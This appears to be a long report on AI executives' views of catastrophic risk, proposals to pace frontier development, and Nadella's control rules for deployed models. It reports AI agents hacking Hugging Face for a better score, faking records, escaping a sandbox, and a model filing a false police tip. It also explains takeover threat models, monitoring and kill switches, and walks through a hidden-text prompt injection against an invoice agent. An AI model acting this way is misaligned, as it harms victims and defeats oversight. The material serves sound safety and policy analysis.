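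Chinese executives have tended to stress the dangers of holding back. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated Musk in Shanghai in August 2019 and did not see AI as a threat, because he thought people would always be cleverer than the machines they invented. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued in 2023 that the greatest danger to humanity was an end to innovation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. Alibaba's current chief executive, Eddie Wu, laid out a path to superintelligence in September 2025 whose final stage is AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Wu presented that stage as the goal, whereas Amodei and Schmidt treat it as the main danger. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, acknowledged in January 2026 that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but argued that abandoning it would limit how far civilisation could advance. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely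 speaks in public.

People on both sides of the debate attribute these views to commercial interest. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* found that founders of specialised AI companies warned of extinction, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which had more money at stake, mostly played down the risk. This counts against the charge that the warnings are a sales technique. The pattern has since become less clear, as Suleyman at Microsoft and Pichai at Google have both conceded a real risk. Motives don't settle whether a claim is true, and the arguments can be tested directly.

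### Do people design what AI pursues?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, has the most developed argument for doubting that AI will escape human control. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They argued that humans evolved this urge because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas AI did not evolve this way and would seek power only if somebody built the urge in. LeCun wants engineers to build systems that plan their actions to meet objectives written by people, including guardrails that the systems cannot override.

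Amodei would reply that nobody writes the objectives of today's models in this way. Developers reward some outputs and discourage others, and the model may learn something they did not intend. The July incident supports this view, because OpenAI never gave its agents the objective of attacking Hugging Face, yet its training had encouraged some of the probing that led to the attack. The agents also needed no urge to dominate, because breaking in helped them get a better score. The absence of evolved drives therefore offers little protection once a system is good at finding means to an end.

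The incident fits part of LeCun's case too. There is no sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake, and a different reward might have prevented the behaviour. LeCun also thinks that the language models behind today's agents are the wrong design, so their behaviour doesn't refute his claim about the systems he would build. But the frontier companies are not building his design, so for the next few years his argument is more useful as advice on how to make AI safe than as a reason to expect safe AI. Even with his design, engineers would still struggle to specify exactly what they want. A guardrail against harming people has to define harm, and a capable planner would search for whatever the definition left out.

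Amodei's argument also has a gap between misbehaviour and catastrophe. Suppose that a takeover requires four conditions: a model develops a destructive tendency, the tendency is coherent and lasting, developers fail to catch it, and the model is capable enough to defeat the people who try to stop it. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of a takeover is about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%. Amodei's experiments show that the first condition occurs, and the July incident suggests that developers can be slow to notice. Neither provides much evidence about the last condition. The international report led by Bengio concluded early in 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, as Axios notes. The agents in the July incident were more capable than the models assessed in that report, and Amodei's warning about the botnet implies that the last condition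 is getting easier to meet.

Amodei argues that well-behaved AI systems may not keep the bad ones in check. Companies use similar training methods, and many systems may descend from a few underlying models, so they could all fail in the same way at once. A few misaligned systems might also do great damage if attacking is easier than defending. On balance, his case for taking the risk seriously is stronger than LeCun's case for setting it aside, but it does not support a probability of 25% or any other specific number.

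### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The table sets out what each leader has said and what the words refer to.

| Leader | Company | Date | Estimate or wording | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | September 2026 | Possible within 6–12 months, no probability | A swarm of agents is capable of taking over the internet |
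| Sam Altman | OpenAI | November 2026 | "may also be beyond our control" | People lose control of superintelligence, even if it is aligned |
| Elon Musk | xAI, SpaceX, Tesla | September 2026, through Ted Cruz | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Above zero, no figure | AI catastrophe |
| Lila Ibrahim | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "not zero" | Human extinction |
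| Sundar Pichai | Google | June 2025 | "actually pretty high" | Catastrophe, before allowing for people's response |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | February 2025 | No figure; the law acts as a brake | Deployment of AI for which nobody answers |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft | November 2025 | No figure; nobody has a reassuring answer | Failure to contain superintelligence |
| Bill Gates | Microsoft (co-founder) | July 2023 | No figure; a longer-term question | AI sets goals that conflict with humanity's |
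| Eric Schmidt | Google (former head) | March 2025 | No figure; a serious threat | AI research by AI outruns supervision |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | January 2026 | Science fiction | The end of the world |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | July 2025 | New safety concerns | Harm from superintelligence, kind not stated |
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Quoted September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined |
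| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | June 2023 | A category error; listed as 0% | AI decides to kill humanity |

The estimates in the right-hand column cover at least five different events. Suppose one leader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause at 20% and attributes a third of that risk to loss of control. That leader's estimate for loss of control is about 7%, which is lower than that of a leader who says 10% and means only takeover by AI. Amodei's 2023 figure explicitly included misuse, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI leaders' greatest private fear is a biological weapon, which a person would use. A good part of some headline numbers may therefore reflect dangers other than AI escaping human control.

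Estimates depend as much on the severity of the outcome as on its cause. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites a forecasting study in which the same experts gave a 3% chance of AI ending humanity or permanently crippling it and a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. PauseAI also warns that many people give a p(doom) without stating a time period. A constant risk of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years, so a leader who says "2%" could agree with one who says "18%" if the first means one year and the second means ten.

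Some estimates also depend on what people do. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He separately estimated that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misalignment would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to go about life normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, combines the two into a coin toss over the next year or so. But the coin-flip estimate has no deadline and assumes a reckless race, an assumption the 20% estimate doesn't make. Pichai's "pretty high" also depends on what people do, since he expects them to bring the risk down.

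People also distort these estimates when they repeat them. Musk's range of 10 to 20% often becomes "as high as 20%" or just 20%. LeCun once said that an AI catastrophe was less likely than an asteroid strike, and list-makers have turned this into "less than 0.01%". His more recent comparison, with nuclear holocaust, allows a far higher probability, because most people who study these risks think nuclear war is much more likely than a giant asteroid strike. Anyone comparing the two statements might conclude that LeCun had become more worried, but he may only have picked a different example.

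## Which leaders want AI development to slow down, and on what terms?

In June 2026 Jack Clark told BBC Newsnight that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. He wanted people to have the option of slowing down, because he thought AI was nearing the point where it could develop without human input. MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how to build such a brake. He compared AI with the oil industry at the turn of the last century, when, he said, sensible regulation freed the public from worrying about the oil barons' personalities. The same week, Anthropic welcomed an executive order from President Trump that left safety testing voluntary, and none of the leading companies had said it would pause its own research.

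Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, was Anthropic's first attempt to design the missing pedal.

### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei says two things persuaded him to ask for slower progress: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

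The first would have each frontier company admit a team of embedded evaluators, safety assessors from an organisation such as METR who have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He calls this the key step for verification. A company that slows down in exchange for a competitor's promise needs to know that the competitor is keeping it. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

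Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, even if they have good reasons.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei adds "to the extent this is possible", because each side would have to verify that the other was complying.

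He wants the extra time mainly for alignment research, which is why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying them during a pause would have taught researchers little about the dangers of more capable models.

That is a fair argument about laboratory work, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and write the rules that Amodei now wants urgently. He himself counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. Someone could also use his reasoning to put off a slowdown every year, because next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei would presumably answer that critical capabilities are now too close to keep waiting.

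Amodei also argues that democracies slowing down alone should give up less than their lead. If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they can give up six months and stay in front, but if they give up twelve, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them, "creating significant national security risk".

By Amodei's own figures, the American lead leaves little time for a slowdown. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). But in September he had hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Using up even a twelve-month lead would provide only one extra year. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from lengthening the lead. To lengthen it, Amodei used the same essay to ask Washington to stop sales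 of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to close two ways around such a ban, smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

### Who agreed, and to what

Leaders of three competing labs endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. Musk was the first. He quoted it on X and added "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). His post did not commit his own AI company, SpaceXAI, to anything.

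Altman's post was more specific. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. He did not say in the post how much OpenAI would slow down or who would decide. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

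Hassabis replied in the evening. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct," he wrote. He endorsed the idea without agreeing to any specific terms and, unlike Altman, did not promise to admit evaluators.

In March 2023, Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Berkowitz was nevertheless surprised by Musk in particular, writing that he "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". This is true only if "industry-wide" excludes a letter that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Musk's record is also inconsistent because he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter, and a pause at the frontier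 would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

The 2023 letter was also more specific than anything the executives endorsed in 2026. It set a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, so anyone could see that the labs ignored it. The promise to pace development had no such terms, so nobody could have said on 13 September what would break it.

Outside those labs, Parekh writes, Satya Nadella also said yes within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented. Parekh and Berkowitz record no response from Sundar Pichai or Mark Zuckerberg. Hassabis comes closest to speaking for Google, since he is also chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

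Huang and Amodei disagree about more than speed. They have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a second post by the same writer. Nvidia makes the kind of chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, so Huang would have a commercial reason to oppose the plan even if he shared Amodei's fears.

### From an agreement to a law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, in which he outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles:

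- *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- *Embedded evaluators.* The step that Anthropic took voluntarily would become a duty for its competitors too.
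- *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company would have to wait before it used a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- *Pacing the frontier.* Above certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The proposal mostly avoids the September plan's antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with one another. States could also go further than the federal government in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei on this point because he wants states to be free to respond to frontier AI as they see fit.

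The speed limit is the newest part. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, and a compulsory wait would interrupt that loop once per generation. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months and could not start on the next without the last one's help, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half, and a 90-day wait by three-quarters. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait.

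Under the wording "significantly more capable", a company could reach the same level of capability through a series of modest improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule. Whoever enforces the rule would need a way to count those improvements together.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants it to start only when a company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that public release is risky, because users may trick a model into doing harm, but letting the model build its own successor is riskier. A company that does not trust its model with the public therefore shouldn't trust it with AI research. Patel's rule would restrict Anthropic itself, which has stopped the general release of new frontier models, because those models could not work on their successors at all.

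Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal later the same day. They want "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Altman put it (quoted in Landymore). The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. Amodei's speed limit would let a company reach any level of capability if it waited and passed the tests, whereas Altman's limits would let it go as fast as it liked until it reached a ceiling. The two men are closer on Amodei's fifth principle, since a capability threshold is also a ceiling until safety measures catch up.

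Someone would have to set the limit on AI development. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has taken employees through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means". He likes the idea of choosing a speed and adjusting it to what institutions can handle, but warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later.

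### Why not a pause?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

The first reason is an argument against a pause by democracies alone, and it is much weaker if China pauses too. The second is a reason to finish developing AI eventually, but it might be reasonable to accept a delay of some years in exchange for a much lower risk of disaster. Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on the third reason, the one his critics in AI safety dispute.

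Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. He thinks researchers would need many years of slower development, rather than a year or two, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks the risk can't become "very small" without an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

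The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If it takes eighteen months, the United States might be able to slow down for long enough while staying ahead, with export controls extending its lead. If it takes ten years, no version of Amodei's plan can work without China's cooperation. Nobody can yet estimate the time confidently, because no one has aligned a superintelligence and researchers disagree about what would prove that someone had. That uncertainty is a reason to start working on the agreement with China early, which Amodei's second essay barely discusses.

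### Sacks's dare

On 12 September David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the rules written in their own favour. He argued that these companies are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

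In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would not suspend antitrust law in return "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed replacing product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause, with an approval process. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies, and he questioned whether METR, Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator, was independent.

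Sacks's dare is partly reasonable. No law stops a company from delaying its own model, and a leader who believes the next one may be catastrophic has a reason to wait whatever competitors do. But Sacks doesn't address what happens if only one company waits. A competitor then releases the dangerous model a few months later, and the cautious company has lost the influence it hoped to use. A rule that applies to every company removes that problem, so a sincere executive might ask for one.

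In November, Amodei said he wants regulation in addition to product liability, and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from being sued. This answers Sacks's complaint that an approval regime would displace liability, but not his dislike of the regime itself, because testers who can block a release are in effect approving it. Liability alone deters a company less as the possible damage grows, because the company cannot pay out more than it owns. The botnet Amodei describes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

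Amodei also took up part of the dare. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the period he wants the law to require. The wait doesn't settle whether the company is doing only what is easy, as Sacks could argue, or as much as competition allows, which Amodei could argue is why he needs a law.

### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

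Sacks's suspicion is one form of a broader charge that talk of danger is good for business. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department and says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" against competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more careful. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse and allows that the worry may be genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row.

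The charge that these warnings are marketing is only partly convincing. A warning that a product could kill people advertises its power, but it also attracts regulators and protesters. Nolan reports that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Clark had denied in June that the company was trying to impress paying customers, and said he simply wanted to "tell the world what we're seeing inside these companies".

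The possibility that regulation or a slowdown would protect Anthropic from competitors is more serious. Amodei's law would leave most small developers alone, because it covers only companies at or near the frontier. But a challenger would come under it just as it became a real competitor, and would find audits and evaluators harder to afford than a company worth around a trillion dollars. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also tend to keep companies in their current positions, with Anthropic at or near the top.

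Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own model while others continue counts against the charge, because such a delay has the opposite effect. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can have many causes, and the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before, but the delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the share price had fallen in response.

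Amodei says he wants Anthropic to stay in front to encourage what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company that adopts a good practice puts pressure on the rest to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says that after a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to good practice. Since Amodei grants that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

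Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and his objection holds even if every executive is sincere. Mixed motives are a good reason for someone else to set the pace of development. Clark's comparison with oil regulation supports the same conclusion, as does the November essay, in which government agencies or licensed outsiders do the testing.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

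Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who talks about AI as a race with a winner. Sacks and other prominent Silicon Valley figures made the same objection on the day the first essay came out. Amodei's ceiling on the slowdown is meant to answer it, because democracies that slow down by less than their lead stay ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei further replied in November that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

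The answer holds for a short slowdown if American officials can measure the lead, which may be difficult. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI: in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. He also doubts that a slightly better model would bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, losing a few months of the lead would be less dangerous than Amodei fears, and democracies could safely slow down more.

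A longer slowdown requires China to take part, and Amodei's terms make that harder. He asks Beijing to cooperate on pacing while asking Washington to cut off China's supply of chips. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also treats reciprocal Chinese restraint as essential. On this view, export controls are useful mainly as leverage. Amodei wants to keep them in place during talks, and if he never offers to relax them, China has little to gain from agreeing.

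### Has any company slowed down?

Two companies have delayed training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic followed in November, and Amodei says that no incident prompted its decision. Parekh and Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) describe the measures, which hold back different things.

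| Anthropic's measure | How long | What waits | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Work on security and alignment |
| Waiting period | 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | The new model's use in research on making later models more capable | Its use in safety and security research |
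| Halt to general releases | Until the company's filters against misuse improve | Customers' access to new frontier models | Use inside the company |

The delay to pretraining is the biggest sacrifice among these measures. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop or extend them.

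The halt to releases does less to slow the frontier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the halt is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It may well prevent misuse. But once the 14 days are over, Anthropic's own researchers can still use the models that customers can't yet buy. The gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine may even widen.

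The delays show that training began later than planned, but not that progress slowed. Showing a slowdown would require comparing how fast capabilities grew before and after. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure that might help, based on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. There are also signs that research is speeding up, which could offset the delays. A company whose research doubled in speed would make up a six-week delay in six weeks. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, although Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

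## What off-switches do executives propose?

A company that delays its next model still has to control the ones already at work. Satya Nadella took up this problem on 10 October 2026, four weeks after he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, starts from a loss of traceability. When ordinary software misbehaved, engineers could trace the fault to a particular piece of code. Nobody can trace what a model does to particular training data or weights, yet companies give models their most sensitive data and let them act on it. (By "Super Intelligence" he means today's frontier systems, not only AI far more capable than people.)

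He argues that a company that uses a model remains responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the developer gives. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that a manufacturer can rent a model from another company but still decide for itself what the model may access.

The essay's timing helped it get attention. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) placed it amid a series of incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

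### The model as an insider

In corporate security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor. Perimeter defences do little against insiders, so companies give each one an identity, limit what they can reach, log what they do and keep sensitive systems apart. Nadella would treat every frontier model the same way, whether its weights are open or closed. He does not assume that models are malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or be taken over by an attacker. He also sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so a company can follow his advice without deciding whether Amodei or LeCun is right about what models will pursue.

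The controls have to be outside the model. If the manufacturer only instructs its invoice agent not to change bank details, the agent can still decide to change them. With an outside control, the agent can only send a request to a separate program, which checks it against a list of permissions and refuses any change that isn't allowed, whatever reasons the agent gives. Nadella would separate the model from both the harness (the software that gives it tasks and connects it to tools) and the set of actions it can take.

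Nadella traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He probably means the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Anderson also required the enforcing mechanism to be small enough for people to test thoroughly. A list of permissions can meet that requirement, unlike a second AI model that judges the first. Nadella wants models to test each other, but warns that a company relying on this alone ends up with "nested black boxes".

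Before giving his rules, Nadella demands that developers make models show their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out on the way to an answer. He says developers may not excuse hidden reasoning by claiming that the model thinks in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Customers can't enforce this themselves. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed them only a summary of the reasoning. Nadella adds that even a visible chain of thought is not dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently match what the model is doing.

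### The seven rules

Nadella calls his rules principles of observability:

- *Model diversity.* No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should verify its own work.
- *Observe everything.* Every meaningful action must leave evidence that people can read and nobody can tamper with. The company should be able to reconstruct how a result came about without taking the model's word for it.
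- *Verifiability.* The company must keep testing the whole system, including how it copes with failures, attacks, unusual cases and changes to its parts.
- *Independent controls.* The organisation that uses a model should be able to determine what the model can access and do.
- *Independent auditability.* Whoever checks a model's work must not depend on that model, and no single model should control both the system's behaviour and the evidence about it.
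- *Containment.* The company must assume from the start that the model is compromised. An authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down in the middle of a task.
- *Incident disclosure.* After a failure, the company must promptly tell the people affected, and share with the industry what went wrong and which controls failed.

Containment, which Nadella compares to an "emergency brake", is the only rule that includes an off-switch. The other rules limit how much harm a model can do before someone switches it off, and help people notice when they should. The attack on Hugging Face shows why people need that help, because OpenAI's staff had seen no reason to stop the agents. A tamper-proof log is meant to prevent faked records like those some of the agents produced. METR went against the rule on independent auditability when it used one of the models involved to read the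 evidence.

### An invoice agent that changes bank details

Suppose a thief sends the manufacturer a bill with a message hidden in white text. The message tells the invoice agent that forty suppliers have changed banks and lists new account numbers, all belonging to the thief. The agent's job includes updating supplier records, since suppliers sometimes change banks.

Two rules apply before the bill arrives. Under *verifiability*, the manufacturer has tested the agent with forged bills and found that it sometimes obeys them. It has therefore used *independent controls* to let the agent propose changes to bank details but not make them. A program outside the model holds each change until a clerk has phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

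At ten o'clock the agent reads the bill and starts working through the list. Under *observe everything*, a log records which bill it read, the old and new account numbers and the time of each request. The agent can't edit the log, so if it falsely reports that a supplier confirmed the change by phone, the clerk can see that no call took place.

Two minutes later a second model, from a different developer, flags that one bill has led to dozens of changes. This is an example of *model diversity*. The clerk then pauses the agent halfway down the list, which *containment* makes possible. The pause should also cover any payments the agent has already queued, or the bank may send them that night.

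*Independent auditability* applies once the agent has stopped. An investigator finds the hidden text by reading the log instead of relying on the agent's account of events. Under *incident disclosure*, the manufacturer then warns the forty suppliers. It also tells its software supplier and the model's developer how the trick worked, so that other customers can block it.

The thief gets nothing, mainly because the outside control had already held back every change, rather than because of the off-switch. Without that control, the agent might send one supplier's payment to the thief every minute. Since pausing the agent does not recover money already sent, a clerk who stopped it after five minutes would still lose five payments, and a clerk who was at lunch would lose all forty.

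Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause errors. If the agent has told the bank to pay a bill but has not yet marked it as paid, whoever restarts the work may pay it twice. Nadella does not discuss how to avoid such errors, though any company that adopted his rules would have to work that out.

### Whom the rules leave out

Outside controls are good at enforcing permissions but much worse at judging purposes. A simple program can check whether an account number is on an approved list, but not whether a bill for steel is honest or a tip to the police is true. The manufacturer could block every action that requires such a judgement, but it bought the agent partly to make those judgements. Companies will be tempted to widen an agent's permissions each time a refusal costs them money.

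Capable models may also break through the controls. OpenAI used a sandbox that was separate from its models, but they still escaped it. Nadella concedes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, and he wants the industry to agree on standards for it.

The seven principles are also limited in scope. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) describes them as rules for running AI models inside companies. A manufacturer can apply them to its invoice agent, but it has no power over a model that a developer is still training or testing, as OpenAI was in July. Developers could apply the same rules to their own experiments, and the July incident suggests they should. But Nadella's essay is mainly about deployment, and he does not propose a law requiring anyone to comply.

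Nadella's advice suits Microsoft, which sells access to several developers' models through its cloud, along with software that gives agents identities, restricts their access and logs their activity. A customer who wanted more than one model, with controls independent of each, could buy all of it from Microsoft. But the essay doesn't mention these products, and security engineers recommended limited privileges and reliable logs long before companies sold AI agents. Microsoft's commercial interest explains Nadella's omissions better than it justifies rejecting his advice.

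### Clark: a switch that outsiders can check

Jack Clark's suggestion applies to AI developers. In an interview the BBC published on 14 September, Faisal Islam asked him whether Anthropic could shut down its own models. Clark replied that most labs, including Anthropic, can do this. He then asked whether the law should require every company to have a "kill switch" and whether it should be "verifiable by a third party". He said society "might want to eventually pass rules around that" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*).

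The words "might" and "eventually" make this much weaker than the call for mandatory switches that headlines reported. Clark was less cautious in describing the danger, saying, "We are rolling dice with immense risks." He said agents had lied and tried to escape in Anthropic's simulations a year earlier, and that the same kind of behaviour was now appearing in real systems.

The useful part of Clark's idea is verification. If most labs already have an off-switch, a law requiring one would change little, but an outside tester could find out whether the switches work. The tester might choose a model without warning, ask the company to stop every copy, and time how long it takes. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could run this test.

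A drill would test the company's records as well as its machinery, since the company can't stop a copy it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, took four days to find the last version of its research model. But a model that stops in a drill might still resist a real shutdown, so a successful drill would be better evidence about the company than about the model.

Clark's question does not specify what the switch would have to stop. A rule covering only models on sale would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack. Ted Lieu's bill in the House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, addresses compulsory shutdown.

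Anthropic sells access to its models, so a compulsory off-switch would impose costs on its business. Competitors would face costs too, and Anthropic says it already has the systems the switch would require.

### Earlier proposals, from power grids to robots

Microsoft asked for a compulsory off-switch more than three years before Nadella's essay. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, introduced *Governing AI*, a five-point plan for regulation. One point was that the law should require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Smith compared them to the brakes engineers build into lifts, school buses and high-speed trains.

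Under this plan, the government would define which systems counted as high-risk. Developers would have to build in a way for people to stop these systems, and operators would have to test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, which could provide a second means of control if the first failed. The second is a strength because it doesn't depend on the same software as the first.

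The 2023 plan covered fewer systems than Nadella's, leaving out office agents like the one paying invoices, but it would have required the off-switch by law. In his 2026 essay, Nadella asked for industry standards instead. Falling risk does not easily explain the change, because he also describes the systems as more capable and no better understood. One possible reason is that the 2023 duties would have applied to a small class of systems, whereas a law covering every capable agent would apply to much of what Microsoft sells.

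Mustafa Suleyman wants to control AI before anyone needs to switch it off. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he uses "containment" to mean society's ability to control a technology and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage of development or use. This is much broader than Nadella's containment of a single model, and includes audits, treaties, regulation and using bottlenecks such as chip supply to gain time.

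In November 2025, Suleyman applied this to what Microsoft builds, under the name "humanist superintelligence". He wants very capable systems that serve people, work within limits and mostly specialize in fields such as medicine, instead of one system with wide autonomy. The following month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control.

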